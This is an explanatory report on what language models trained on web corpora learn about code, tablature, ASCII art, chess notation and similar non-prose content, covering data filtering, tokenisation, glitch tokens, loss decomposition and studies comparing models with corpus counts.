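# What language models trained on web text learn about code, music notation, ASCII art and other non-prose content

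## What a web corpus contains besides prose, and how a model is trained on it

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Developers make one by running a neural network over a corpus, a very large body of text, and adjusting the network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that its estimates improve. Most of the text comes from web pages, which contain not only sentences but also program code, the markup that lays out the page, guitar tablature, pictures made of keyboard characters, records of chess games, and error logs. This report calls such material "non-prose content". In the summer of 2020, people began actively discussing how much of it models learn and why they learn some kinds better than others.

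### The demonstrations of 2020

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020, gave selected outsiders access in June, and let in more in July. The model had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. By July people were using it to produce things that don't look much like language. MIT Technology Review's report that month, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, mentions guitar tabs, computer code, and page layouts that the web developer Sharif Shameem got by typing requests like "a button that looks like a watermelon". John Carmack, a programmer famous for the game *Doom*, was unnerved by the "almost accidental" discovery that GPT-3 could sort of write code. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up from the same summer, adds working apps in React (a JavaScript library for web interfaces)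 and colour scales in hexadecimal code, which Components AI got by first showing the model a few words and emoji with their colours.

Demonstrations like these don't show how good the model was, because people post what works. Arram Sabeti (2020), in his post *GPT-3*, says he got the model to write guitar tabs but prints none, and for about two thirds of the examples he does print, he says he picked the best of a few tries. A musician in the thread *Interesting prompt ideas* on OpenAI's user forum was less impressed, reporting that GPT-3 wrote tabs "albeit sloppily", and only after seeing an example. Character pictures were worse. In another thread, *"ASCII art" is nonsensical*, a user reports that one GPT-3 model answered every request, from a bird to the Death Star, with the same drawing, signed "jgs". The code demonstrations need a caveat too, since GPT-3 solved none of the problems in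 a fixed programming test that OpenAI later ran.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Pile* that GPT-3 could produce plausible code completions although its training data held no explicitly gathered code. The code it had seen presumably came from tutorials, forum answers and blog posts that OpenAI had collected as ordinary web text.

### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software cuts the corpus into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a run of spaces or a single byte, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 50,000 in GPT-2's case. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. The training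 procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Its only objective is to lower the average loss over all the tokens, called the cross-entropy loss.

This procedure treats a sentence and a guitar tab the same way. After `for i in range(`, the next token is probably a number or the name of a variable. After `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`, it is probably the start of a knight move for Black. Each of these predictions counts as much in training as predicting the next word of a news story. As a result, a model can learn a notation that nobody chose to teach it, but a notation that fills one page in a million has very little influence on the weights.

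*OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a training run that can be audited from end to end, describes joining documents with a marker between them and cutting the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. The model can look back across the marker, so it may predict the first line of a Python file with the end of an unrelated recipe still in its context. No document appeared twice in that run, so the model saw each music tab or ASCII drawing only once, apart from copies elsewhere on the web.

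A model fresh from this process is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because the web also contains lists of questions. The surest way to get a guitar tab from a base model is to begin one. GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, which is why the people behind the demonstrations spent so much effort on prompts. Chatbots are models that have also gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

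The boundary has since blurred. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and code, describes a first stage of training on 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. The second stage uses 100 billion tokens, including a large amount of maths and coding problems, question-and-answer pairs and examples of following instructions. The third stage uses long documents. The developers call the result a base model and only then begin post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. That ran for about five days on the largest model and then, for an updated release, another 21 days on 224 processors. A recent base model is therefore weaker evidence of what raw web text teaches than GPT-3 is, even though GPT-3 is old and weak by present standards.

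The loss also gives a way to check the story of 2020 without relying on screenshots. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 and GPT-3 over samples of many kinds of text and divided the total loss by the number of bytes, which makes models with different tokens comparable. On code from GitHub, the site where programmers publish their projects, the loss was 1.65 bits per byte for the largest GPT-2 and 0.56 for the largest GPT-3. On ordinary web pages, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.71. A low loss is easier to reach on code than on prose because code repeats the same indentation and opening lines in file after file. GPT-3 may also have seen some of the same files in training. Still, the loss on code fell nearly threefold, though OpenAI had not set out to collect code, so the demonstrations were selected but reflected a real improvement.

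### What the text holds

The main kinds of non-prose content look like this, one invented line of each:

```
program code      for i in range(10): print(i)
web markup        <a href="/tabs">Guitar tabs</a>
page styling      h1 { color: red; }
mathematics       \frac{a+b}{2}
structured data   {"name": "Ann", "age": 41}
guitar tab        e|--0--3--5--3--0--|
folk tune (ABC)   |: G2 B2 d2 B2 | c2 A2 G4 :|
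character art     =^..^=
chess record      1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6
server log        2020-07-20 14:03:11 ERROR disk full
```

In a guitar tab, each line stands for a string and each number for a fret. ABC is a way to type tunes, using letters for the notes and digits for their lengths. The line of mathematics is in LaTeX, the typesetting language many scientists use for their papers, and it prints as a fraction.

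Most of this material has linguistic features, though people sometimes call it "non-linguistic". A programming language has a stricter grammar than English, and code is full of English words in its keywords, variable names and comments. A tab usually comes with a song title, chord names and lyrics. A message such as `ERROR disk full` is close to a sentence. What a model has learned from English helps it with most of these, so success on code is weak evidence that next-token training can teach a notation from nothing. Pictures made of characters are much closer to being non-linguistic, because the meaning of a slash in a drawing depends only on its position on the page.

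The trouble with the label shows up as soon as anyone tries to measure. The Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI built as an open training corpus, is a good place to try, because Gao and colleagues printed the share of every one of its 22 sources. Six of them matter most here:

| Source in the Pile | Share of bytes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 18.11% | web pages from Common Crawl |
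| ArXiv | 8.96% | scientific papers in LaTeX |
| Github | 7.59% | program code |
| Stack Exchange | 5.13% | questions and answers, many of them about programming |
| DM Mathematics | 1.24% | maths problems phrased as English prompts |
| Ubuntu IRC | 0.88% | chat logs from a technical support channel |

Code files make up less than 8% of the Pile. Adding papers, programming answers and maths problems brings the non-prose share to about 23%, although a LaTeX paper is mostly English paragraphs with formulas in between. Neither figure includes the code and tablature inside ordinary web pages, which must be where the code and tablature in GPT-3's training data came from.

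Gao and colleagues say they included GitHub because GPT-3 had shown an unplanned ability with code, and they hoped that adding code deliberately would do better still. Including code is now standard practice. *OPEN-1B* uses a mix of some 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% from the web and the rest largely code and mathematical writing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) divides 10.6 trillion tokens into web text, source code and mathematics. Its code portion has files from public repositories, web pages containing code, and a great deal of material made for training, such as programs paired with summaries, tests, or translations into another programming language. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports about 23 trillion tokens in its main training phase, counting repeats. Some 3.4 trillion of these (about 15%) are code, and 1.4 trillion (about 6%) come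 from dedicated mathematics collections. These are shares of tokens, so they aren't exactly comparable with The Pile's, which are shares of bytes. Another 1.6 trillion tokens are worked examples in the style of post-training, although this phase is nominally for raw text.

Code is no longer an incidental part of training data, so nobody can tell from a strong coding model of 2026 what it would have learned from web pages alone. By contrast, none of the Pile's 22 sources is a collection of tablature, chess records or character pictures, and neither is any of the four public datasets behind OPEN-1B. If a model trained on such a mix can write a guitar tab, it most likely learned from tabs that happened to be in the web pages and code repositories.

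### From web page to training text

The web contains many examples of code, music notation, ASCII art and other non-prose content. Fewer reach the model, because pages first pass through several programs that were written with articles in mind.

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages stored as HTML, with menus, adverts and scripts mixed in. The first step is to run an extractor, a program that tries to keep the main text and drop the rest. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three widely used ones. The oldest, jusText, cuts the page into blocks and judges each block by features such as its length, how much of it is links, and how many stopwords it has (words like "the" and "of"). A guitar tab has no stopwords, so jusText is likely to drop it. Trafilatura also tries to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse works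 by simple rules about HTML tags and is fast. The choice of extractor matters more than most corpus builders had assumed. When Li and colleagues put the same crawl through each extractor and then the same filters, 61% of the pages that survived did so under only one of the three.

They also tested how the choice of extractor affects what a model learns from tables. They gathered web pages containing data tables, extracted the text with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, and mixed each version with ordinary web text so that it made up a fifth of the mixture. They then trained a 7-billion-weight model on each mixture and tested it with questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's text answered 11.9% correctly, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura, 1.6% for jusText and 1.1% for a model trained without any table pages. All the scores are low, but the three extractors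 were given the same pages, so the differences between their models' scores come from the extraction. jusText generally deletes tables, which is why its model did little better than the one trained without table pages.

Extraction also damages code, though it is unclear how badly. *AICC* (2025), which presents a corpus made with a new extractor that uses a language model, reports that older tools lose the indentation in code blocks. On its measure of similarity between extracted and original code, where 1 is identical, trafilatura scores 0.13 and the new tool 0.91, though the new tool's builders did the scoring. When Li and colleagues trained models on extracted pages with code, trafilatura held up well, while models trained on jusText's output lagged by up to 3.6 percentage points on a set of short Python problems. Models may be able to learn a fair amount from mangled code, or the file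 repositories in most corpora may make up for the damage. A notation without such repositories would have nothing to make up for it.

Forums are an important special case because people share music tabs and code snippets there. The cleaning library `newspaper` tries to extract the main content of a page, and on a discussion thread it can keep a single post and discard the rest.

White space is the next thing to go wrong. In HTML a run of spaces counts as one space, and a browser will show it that way unless the author has marked the passage as preformatted. Many cleaning programs follow the same rule, because in prose the extra spaces are noise. Take a small house:

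```
    /\
   /  \
  /____\
  |    |
  |____|
```

A cleaner that reduces each run of spaces to one, and leaves the line breaks alone, turns it into this:

```
 /\
 / \
 /____\
 | |
 |____|
```

If the cleaner also treats line breaks as spaces, the drawing enters the corpus as `/\ / \ /____\ | | |____|`. The visible characters are all still there in the right order, but the slope of the roof is lost because it depended entirely on the spaces. Many different drawings would produce the same string, so a model could not learn which one the artist drew from any amount of training on it. Python code has a similar weakness because it uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop.

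A trained model's input can also lose its formatting. AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd behaviour of such systems, describes pasting a drawing made of text characters into Bing's chat window. The window stripped the formatting when the message was sent, so the chatbot received a jumble of underscores and slashes. It replied that the jumble spelled "BING".

Quality filters run after extraction. To keep C4 to natural language, Raffel and colleagues at Google removed every Common Crawl page that contained a curly bracket, because curly brackets appear in many programming languages but very seldom in ordinary writing. The rule applies to whole pages, so it also removes a plain English tutorial that includes three lines of JavaScript with a curly bracket. Of the ten samples above, it removes the page styling, the fraction and the structured data, but keeps the Python loop. Another C4 rule keeps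 only lines that end in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. All seven remaining samples fail that test, including the loop, and so does every line of the house. GPT-3's filters must have been less strict, or it would have had no code to learn from.

Later corpora rely more on a trained classifier that scores each page. The pipeline in Li and colleagues' experiments keeps roughly the top 11% of pages, and FineWeb-Edu, one of the sources in OPEN-1B, keeps the pages that look educational. The score of a tablature page probably depends on how much explanation surrounds the tab, but nobody seems to have measured this.

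Deduplication removes copies. OpenAI measured the overlap between documents in GPT-3's data and dropped near-duplicates, which shrank the datasets by about 10% on average. Mellum2's developers removed duplicate code files, while *OPEN-1B*'s developers did no deduplication of their own and left in the overlap between their two web sources. People copy non-prose content a lot (the same tab on a dozen sites, the same software licence at the top of a million files), so deduplication can change how often a given piece appears in the training data by a large factor.

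In the claim that a language model learns everything in its corpus, "corpus" has to mean the text left after this processing. A model that can't read a table may have failed to learn tables or may never have seen one, and its behavior doesn't show which.

### Tokens, and the ones that go wrong

The last step is tokenisation, which requires building a tokeniser. The usual method starts from single bytes. A program counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Across the Pile, a GPT-2 token covers about 3.4 bytes on average. The four spaces in front of the peak of the house may become four tokens or one, depending on the tokeniser. If they become one, the model has to learn from examples that this token is four columns wide.

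Developers build the tokeniser before training and don't change it afterwards, so a model can end up with tokens it handles badly. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* recounts how, in 2023, its author and Jessica Rumbelow came across a set of tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT-3 behave strangely. Asked to repeat one of these "glitch tokens", a model might return an unrelated word. The usual explanation is that the strings were common enough in the text used to build the tokeniser to get their own tokens, but so rare in the model's training text that the model had little chance to learn how they are used.

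Counts in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, support this for most of the known cases. Of its 20,610 files, four contain the token `catentry`, which comes from an inventory format. Five contain `UCHIJ`, always as part of a longer string in crash logs from the game Minecraft. None contain `EStreamFrame`, which comes from a Python library for the games shop Steam. Much of the list consists of similar fragments of logs, game scripts, colour codes and web-page markup. Many glitch tokens are strings from non-prose content that entered the tokeniser's vocabulary but rarely appeared in the training text.

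The explanation is incomplete, though. GPT-2 has separate tokens for the garbled sequence "ÃÂ" repeated 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64 times. Such garbling appears across the web when software misreads an encoding, but the very long runs trace back to a single website, where a few old comments hold more than 600,000 of the characters. The string occurred many times but in few places, so a second body of text isn't needed to explain these tokens. The tokenisers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have none of them. The token " practition" probably exists because the tokeniser built " practitioner" in stages, and once the full word had its own token, the fragment appeared only in misspellings.

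The token `.[`, a full stop and an opening bracket, contradicts the explanation. It occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly where a Wikipedia sentence ends and a footnote number begins, yet it behaves like a glitch token. The person who compiled the counts suggests that what matters is how much a token helps in predicting what follows. A footnote bracket gives almost no information about the next sentence, so GPT-2 would learn to give it little weight, and the same might be true of a lone Russian letter in English text. The idea is reasonable, but it is one person's reading of a list, with no experiment to support it.

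OpenWebText is also only a recreation of the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The token `cffffcc` never occurs in it, yet GPT-2, given only that token, almost always continues with `00` and then some code. `cffffcc00` is a real string, apparently the code for yellow text in the game World of Warcraft. GPT-2 could hardly have learned it from anywhere except its training text, so OpenAI's corpus must have contained a little game script that OpenWebText lacks, and that was enough for the model to learn how the string continues.

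## What it means to learn the distribution of a corpus

People who say that a language model learns everything in its corpus often mean, more carefully, that it learns the corpus's distribution. The distribution gives the conditional probability of each possible next token after any possible stretch of text. A model has learned the distribution if it assigns the same probabilities. This claim is precise, and researchers can partly check it, but a model can match the distribution very closely on average and still be very bad at guitar tablature.

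### The loss and its floor

Suppose that in a collection of chess records Black answers `1. e4` with `e5` in half the games, `c5` in a quarter, and `e6` and `c6` in an eighth each. (These frequencies are invented, and real players have more replies.) A predictor that sees only White's move minimizes its average loss by giving the four replies those probabilities. Its loss is then 1 bit on half the games, 2 bits on a quarter and 3 bits on the rest, which averages 1.75 bits. This minimum is the entropy of the reply, a property of the games whatever the model. A model that gives each reply a probability of a quarter has a loss of 2 bits every time. The extra 0.25 bits is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true frequencies.

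The same split holds for a whole corpus:

```
L = H + D,    where D is the average of log2(p / q)
```

*L* is the cross-entropy loss and *H* is the entropy of the text. For each token that came next, *p* is its true probability and *q* is the probability the model gave it. *D* is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds its theory of training on this property. Learning the distribution means bringing *D* down to zero. Training does not change *H*, but more context can lower it. A predictor that also sees who is playing Black should have a loss below 1.75 bits.

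Nobody knows *H* for real text, so nobody knows *D* either. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a single word gives no way to tell the two apart. One workaround is to train models of increasing size and fit a curve to their losses. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) does this for images, video, mathematical problems and other data. The losses follow a power law plus a constant, and the constant estimates the entropy.

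The lowest loss a model could reach on English is still unknown. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) ran four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on web text from C4. The loss per character was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so the entropy could be much lower. For poems, the loss did seem to level off, at a higher value. We can infer very little about code or tablature from these results, because C4's filters had removed most of both.

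### What one notation adds to the average

The loss is an average over tokens, so it can be broken up by kind of content:

```
L = w1 (H1 + D1) + w2 (H2 + D2) + ...
```

Each *w* is one kind of content's share of the tokens, and each kind has its own entropy and divergence. Suppose music notation is 0.01% of the tokens, and a model that has learned only its surface features has a loss of 3 bits per token on it. If the model then masters the notation and its loss there drops to the entropy, say 1 bit, the average loss falls by 0.0001 × 2, or 0.0002 bits. If the average was 2.5 bits, that is an improvement of one part in 12,500. Even going from uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens (15.6 bits) to predicting every note correctly with certainty would lower the average by only 0.0016 bits.

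The sum also shows exactly when a low average guarantees anything about music. No term in *D* is negative, so the divergence on music can't be larger than the total divergence divided by music's share. To be sure that a model is within 0.1 bits of the floor on music, we would need to know that its total divergence is below 0.00001 bits. Even a remarkably good model, with a total divergence of 0.01 bits, would only be guaranteed to be within 100 bits per token of the floor on music, which is too loose to be useful. The only practical option is to measure the loss on music separately, as Gao and colleagues did for code.

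Content that has little weight in the average loss can still amount to a lot of text. In Olmo 3's first training stage, which used 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.01% would be 590 million tokens. Whether a model learns from those tokens depends on more than their weight in the average loss.

*The quantization model of neural scaling* writes the expected loss as a sum over skills, each weighted by the fraction of samples that rely on it. The simple version assumes that every sample relies on just one skill, which can't be right for music notation. A guitar tab, for example, relies on both keeping columns aligned and knowing which note each fret on each string gives. Keeping columns aligned also helps with tables and program output, so that skill has a far larger weight than tablature does. The weight of knowing the notes comes only from tablature and prose about guitars.

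### Frequencies, causes and uses

"Learning the distribution" leaves open which distribution is meant. The most literal reading is the empirical next-token distribution, obtained by counting. If `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and `Nc6` follows it 800 times, then `Nc6` has probability 0.8. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a program that looks up every word that ever followed "Sherlock Holmes" and picks one in proportion to its count. If the full name never occurred, the program drops the first word and looks up "Holmes".

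A model that could assign any probabilities in any context would minimize its training loss by matching how often each token follows that context in the corpus. For each context, the average loss over its occurrences is the entropy of these frequencies plus the model's divergence from them, so it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) uses these frequencies as its yardstick for this reason.

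Most contexts of more than about 20 tokens occur only once, so the counts give probability 1 to the token that followed. A model that perfectly minimised the training loss would therefore be close to a recording of the corpus. It would reproduce every tab in the corpus, but could predict a new one only by dropping words from the context, as in the Sherlock Holmes example.

A more interesting target than the corpus itself is the process that produced it, such as chess players who know the rules, a guitarist working out a song, or a server that logs errors. The corpus is only a sample of what these processes could have produced, so a model should be tested on new text from the same source. A model that matched the process would assign sensible probabilities to moves in a chess position that no recorded game had reached.

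Text may not be enough to identify the process that produced it. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that a body of text is consistent with very many hypotheses about its causes, especially when it has many authors and a lot of noise, so even perfect inference could leave uncertainty. For example, most tablature gives the string and fret but leaves out how long each note lasts, because the reader already knows the song. A model trained only on tablature could predict it well without being able to work out the rhythm.

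Users care about whether the model can use the content on request, and this can differ from both of the others. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of asking a base model for the solution to an unsolved research problem. Even if the model had somehow worked out the solution, giving it would be the wrong prediction, because web pages that raise the question don't go on to answer it. The same could happen with a request for a tab, since "Does anyone have the tab for this?" may well be followed on a forum by "I'm looking for it too". A model with a divergence of zero would give that reply as often as forum users do. Post-training changes which text the model predicts, so that a question is now followed by a reply from someone who answers it, but the model still has to predict which answer that person would give.

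Skill at predicting one token may also fail to carry over to writing a whole piece. In the discussion under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one commenter relays an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. People wrote the training text, but when a model generates text it has to continue its own output. If it writes in a chess commentary that the queen was captured when she wasn't, the following tokens build on a mistake that no chess book contains. Suppose each token carried a 1% risk of an unrecoverable error. Fewer than one tab in a hundred would then reach 500 tokens without one. The weak point is the assumption that errors are unrecoverable, since a writer who notices a slip can correct it. Another commenter replies that prompts people write are just as foreign to the training data as the model's own output. Even if both objections hold,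 a low loss on existing tabs doesn't measure how well a model writes new ones.

### The argument that low loss requires learning everything

The argument that good enough prediction requires learning everything became popular with GPT-3. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, set it out in 2020 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces brings this down to about 5 bits, learning to spell to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to somewhat below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and argues that the remaining gap must reflect abilities the model still lacks, such as keeping track of who is dead, following an argument, or working out what the guests at a dinner party are scheming.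 He asks in what sense a model that closed this gap would not understand.

Part of this is true. People leave traces of what they know in what they write, and by the definition of *D*, a model that misses one of these regularities needs more bits to encode the text. The difference can be very small, as Gwern's own example shows. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" uses one more bit than a model that predicts the pronoun correctly. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this is about 0.014 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the error.

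The argument then depends on the easy regularities running out, so that any further fall in the loss has to come from learning the hard ones. Gwern's phrase for this is "the last bits are deepest". This seems right for English spelling and grammar. But a bit saved by memorising a string from Minecraft crash logs lowers the loss as much as a bit saved by working out who the murderer is in a mystery, and the web has an enormous supply of strings to memorise. Gwern lists among his reasons for doubt that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning to reason.

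The essay explains why a model would learn rules instead of memorising examples. A neural network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for addition, so at first memorising takes less space. The web contains far too many sums to store, though, and at some point the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them. This is a good argument for arithmetic, but it suggests the opposite for a notation with only a few hundred examples on the web, because storing those examples may always take less space than learning the rules.

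Finally, the loss has to get low enough. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions for this, including an objective that keeps improving the approximation of the data, and data whose complexity is almost unlimited but still learnable. Gwern calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it didn't convince him at first. It reminded him of algorithms that solve every problem in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind because the loss kept falling as predicted and new abilities came with it.

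The falling average loss was good evidence that scaling would keep working, and later models confirmed it. It was much weaker evidence that a model learns *everything*, since the average can fall without every term in it falling. GPT-3's 0.71 bits per byte on ordinary web pages is about the same as Gwern's estimate for people, yet GPT-3 plainly did not understand everything. The comparison is loose, because the texts differ and Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments with human guessers gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Still, it suggests that a model can match the human average by being much better than people at some kinds of text and much worse at others.

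The pseudonymous writer janus makes a bolder claim in the essay "Simulators". Its central claim, quoted in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, is that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by" all the examples together, not by the best single example. In chess, a million games by mediocre players might contain enough information to work out how to play well, though none of them is a good game.

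The reply is that a model trained on those games has to predict mediocre moves. If it started playing brilliantly during training, that would count as an error, and further training would remove it. I think both sides can be right, because one is describing what the model represents and the other what it outputs. Predicting a mediocre player well may require representing the strong move that the player is about to miss. If so, the knowledge is in the model, but its most likely output is still the mediocre move, and getting it to produce the strong one requires a separate step.

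### A regularity that no feasible model can use

Yudkowsky's post illustrates a hard limit on learning "everything" in a corpus with a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from (the plaintext). A hash is the output of a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string of fixed length that looks random. Running the function forwards takes a tiny fraction of a second, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards except by trying one candidate text after another.

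Suppose the plaintext is 20 random lower-case letters. A model that can't invert the hash has to guess them, which adds 94 bits to its loss. But the hash practically determines the plaintext, so the entropy of the letters given the hash is about zero, and all 94 bits belong to *D*. A model that found this regularity would have a lower loss, but there are about 2 × 10²⁸ candidates. A billion machines each testing a billion candidates a second would need about 600 years to test them all. The person who made the page avoided this search by starting with the plaintext, hashing it, and putting the hash first.

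Only plaintexts that are hard to guess have this property. The string `5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99` is the hash of "password" under an old function called MD5, and a model can memorise the pair.

Yudkowsky used the example for a different purpose, to rebut the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He explains in the comments under *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that this was all he meant to rebut. The example does rebut it, since predicting the hash page takes abilities that its author lacks. But several commenters object that what the loss function would reward is very weak evidence of what a model will learn. The hash page supports their objection equally well, because the loss could always fall further but a model can't achieve some of those reductions.

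*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) accounts for this mathematically by defining entropy relative to an observer with limited computing time. For such an observer, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no structure to learn, although a short program produced it. Under this definition, the 94 bits count toward the floor instead of *D*. The constant in a fitted scaling curve is presumably also this kind of floor, since the curve comes from real models and would level off at what such models can reach. Low loss could therefore require, at most, learning the regularities that a feasible model can exploit.

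### How closely trained models match the counts

Izzo tested how closely real models match the empirical next-token distribution. The test used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. These models suit the test because their training text and its order are public. With an index of the whole corpus, Izzo could count how often any string occurs and what follows it.

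In a plain random sample, about 99% of the contexts would have occurred only once in the Pile, so Izzo grouped contexts by length (from 1 to 64 tokens) and by how often they occur (from once to more than a million times), then drew from each combination. This gave 83,963 contexts. Because the sample is stratified, percentages calculated from it don't describe the Pile as a whole.

For each context, Izzo computed the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the counts:

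```
TV = 1/2 × (sum over all tokens of |model's probability − share in the counts|)
```

The total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the corpus's runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no token in common. If only one token ever followed a context in the corpus, the distance is 1 minus the probability the model gives that token.

For 20% of the sample the distance was at most 0.0056, which is as good as a perfect match. Agreement generally improved with larger models and more training. The other 80% ranged all the way up, with a noticeable bump close to 1 that was still there at the end of training. Long contexts tended towards the extremes, and the models either matched them almost exactly or missed completely. A few of the contexts Izzo prints for the 12-billion-weight model give an idea of the range (entropies in nats, each of which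 is about 1.44 bits):

| Context | Times in the Pile | TV | Entropy of the counts | Entropy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ref-type="supplementary-` | 6,402,143 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `-type="table-fn` | 5,380,615 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| `<type>` | 18,562 | 0.77 | 3.86 | 6.88 |
| `@Expose`, new line, `private String` | 14,151 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 6.91 |
| there are some pretty serious challenges, like | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.15 |

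The best-fitted strings are templates and markup. Izzo chose the printed examples because they are frequent as well as closely fitted, so they don't show that models fit all markup this closely, but the wider figures are consistent with them. In the tenth of the sample with the smallest distances, the median context occurs about 22,000 times, and its continuation is practically certain. A model therefore learns some non-prose content more exactly than the rest of the corpus, because that content is rigid and repeated very often.

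Some frequent code sequences are also among those the model predicts worst. In Java programs, `@Expose` and `private String` precede a variable name, which could be nearly anything. The corpus counts for the next token are about as uncertain as a choice among 310 equally likely tokens, while the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 1,000. The model has learned that a name comes next, but it spreads its probability too thinly over the possible names. It does equally badly on a long run of tabs, which programmers use for indentation.

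The fit is generally worse when the continuation is more open. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counts and the final distance is +0.81 for the largest model. Izzo finds this surprising, since 10,000 examples should be enough to learn the proportions. The measure may explain some of the effect, because small errors across hundreds of tokens add up, but they don't account for a distance of 0.79.

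Izzo checked several possible causes. The last layer of a model computes its scores for all the tokens from a fairly short list of numbers (2,560 in the model with 2.8 billion weights), which limits the distributions it can express. This limit doesn't seem to explain the models' mismatch with the counts, at least on a sample of this size, because fitting the counts directly under that limit alone gave a far better fit than any trained model's. Chance in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, matters a lot for the smallest model. For the larger ones in that comparison, two training runs differ less from each other than either does from the counts, which suggests a consistent bias.

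Context length is a better clue. Among the frequent, open-ended contexts, the model fits longer ones better, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Izzo suggests that a longer input may let the model express more kinds of distribution, and notes that very short contexts contribute little to the training loss. In training, a model rarely has to predict a Java variable name from only four or five tokens. It usually has much of the file as context, including names the programmer has already used. The misfit on `private String` therefore probably overstates how badly the model would do inside an actual program.

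The last row of the table needs a different interpretation, because the median context in the tenth of the sample with the largest distances occurs only twice. For example, the words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the Pile, so the counts give probability 1 to the token that came next, although many other words could have followed. If the model gives that token 0.5%, the distance is 0.995, but 0.5% may be exactly right. The problem is in the counts, since one observation is a very poor estimate of what people write after such a phrase, and a model that matched them would have memorised the sentence.

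Models predict the next text much better in some contexts that are just as rare. Izzo mentions stack traces (the lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) and numbered formats. The exact string is nearly unique in these cases, but the model still gives a reasonable probability to what follows. It can't have learned this by counting what followed that string, so it must be using what it learned from similar strings.

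The study has limits when applied to current systems. The Pythia models are small by the standards of 2026, and the two largest had a mistake in their starting weights that may have made them worse. The method also works only for contexts that occur in the training text, and much of what people ask a model does not. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on small invented languages described in the prompt. In most cases, none of the counts from eight training corpora would have predicted the correct answer.

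## When rare content is learned and when it is not

A model can be unable to use a notation even when the notation is in the corpus and gets through every filter. The notation's frequency, its complexity and the size of the model all affect whether the model learns it. Most of the evidence comes from facts and small invented tasks, because researchers can count those. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments on tablature or chess records.

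### Facts that few pages mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. These counts include documents that don't state the answer. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, only a third held enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may include only three that state the fact.

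People who could see the source text did best on the rare questions, so those questions are probably not just harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the higher accuracy.

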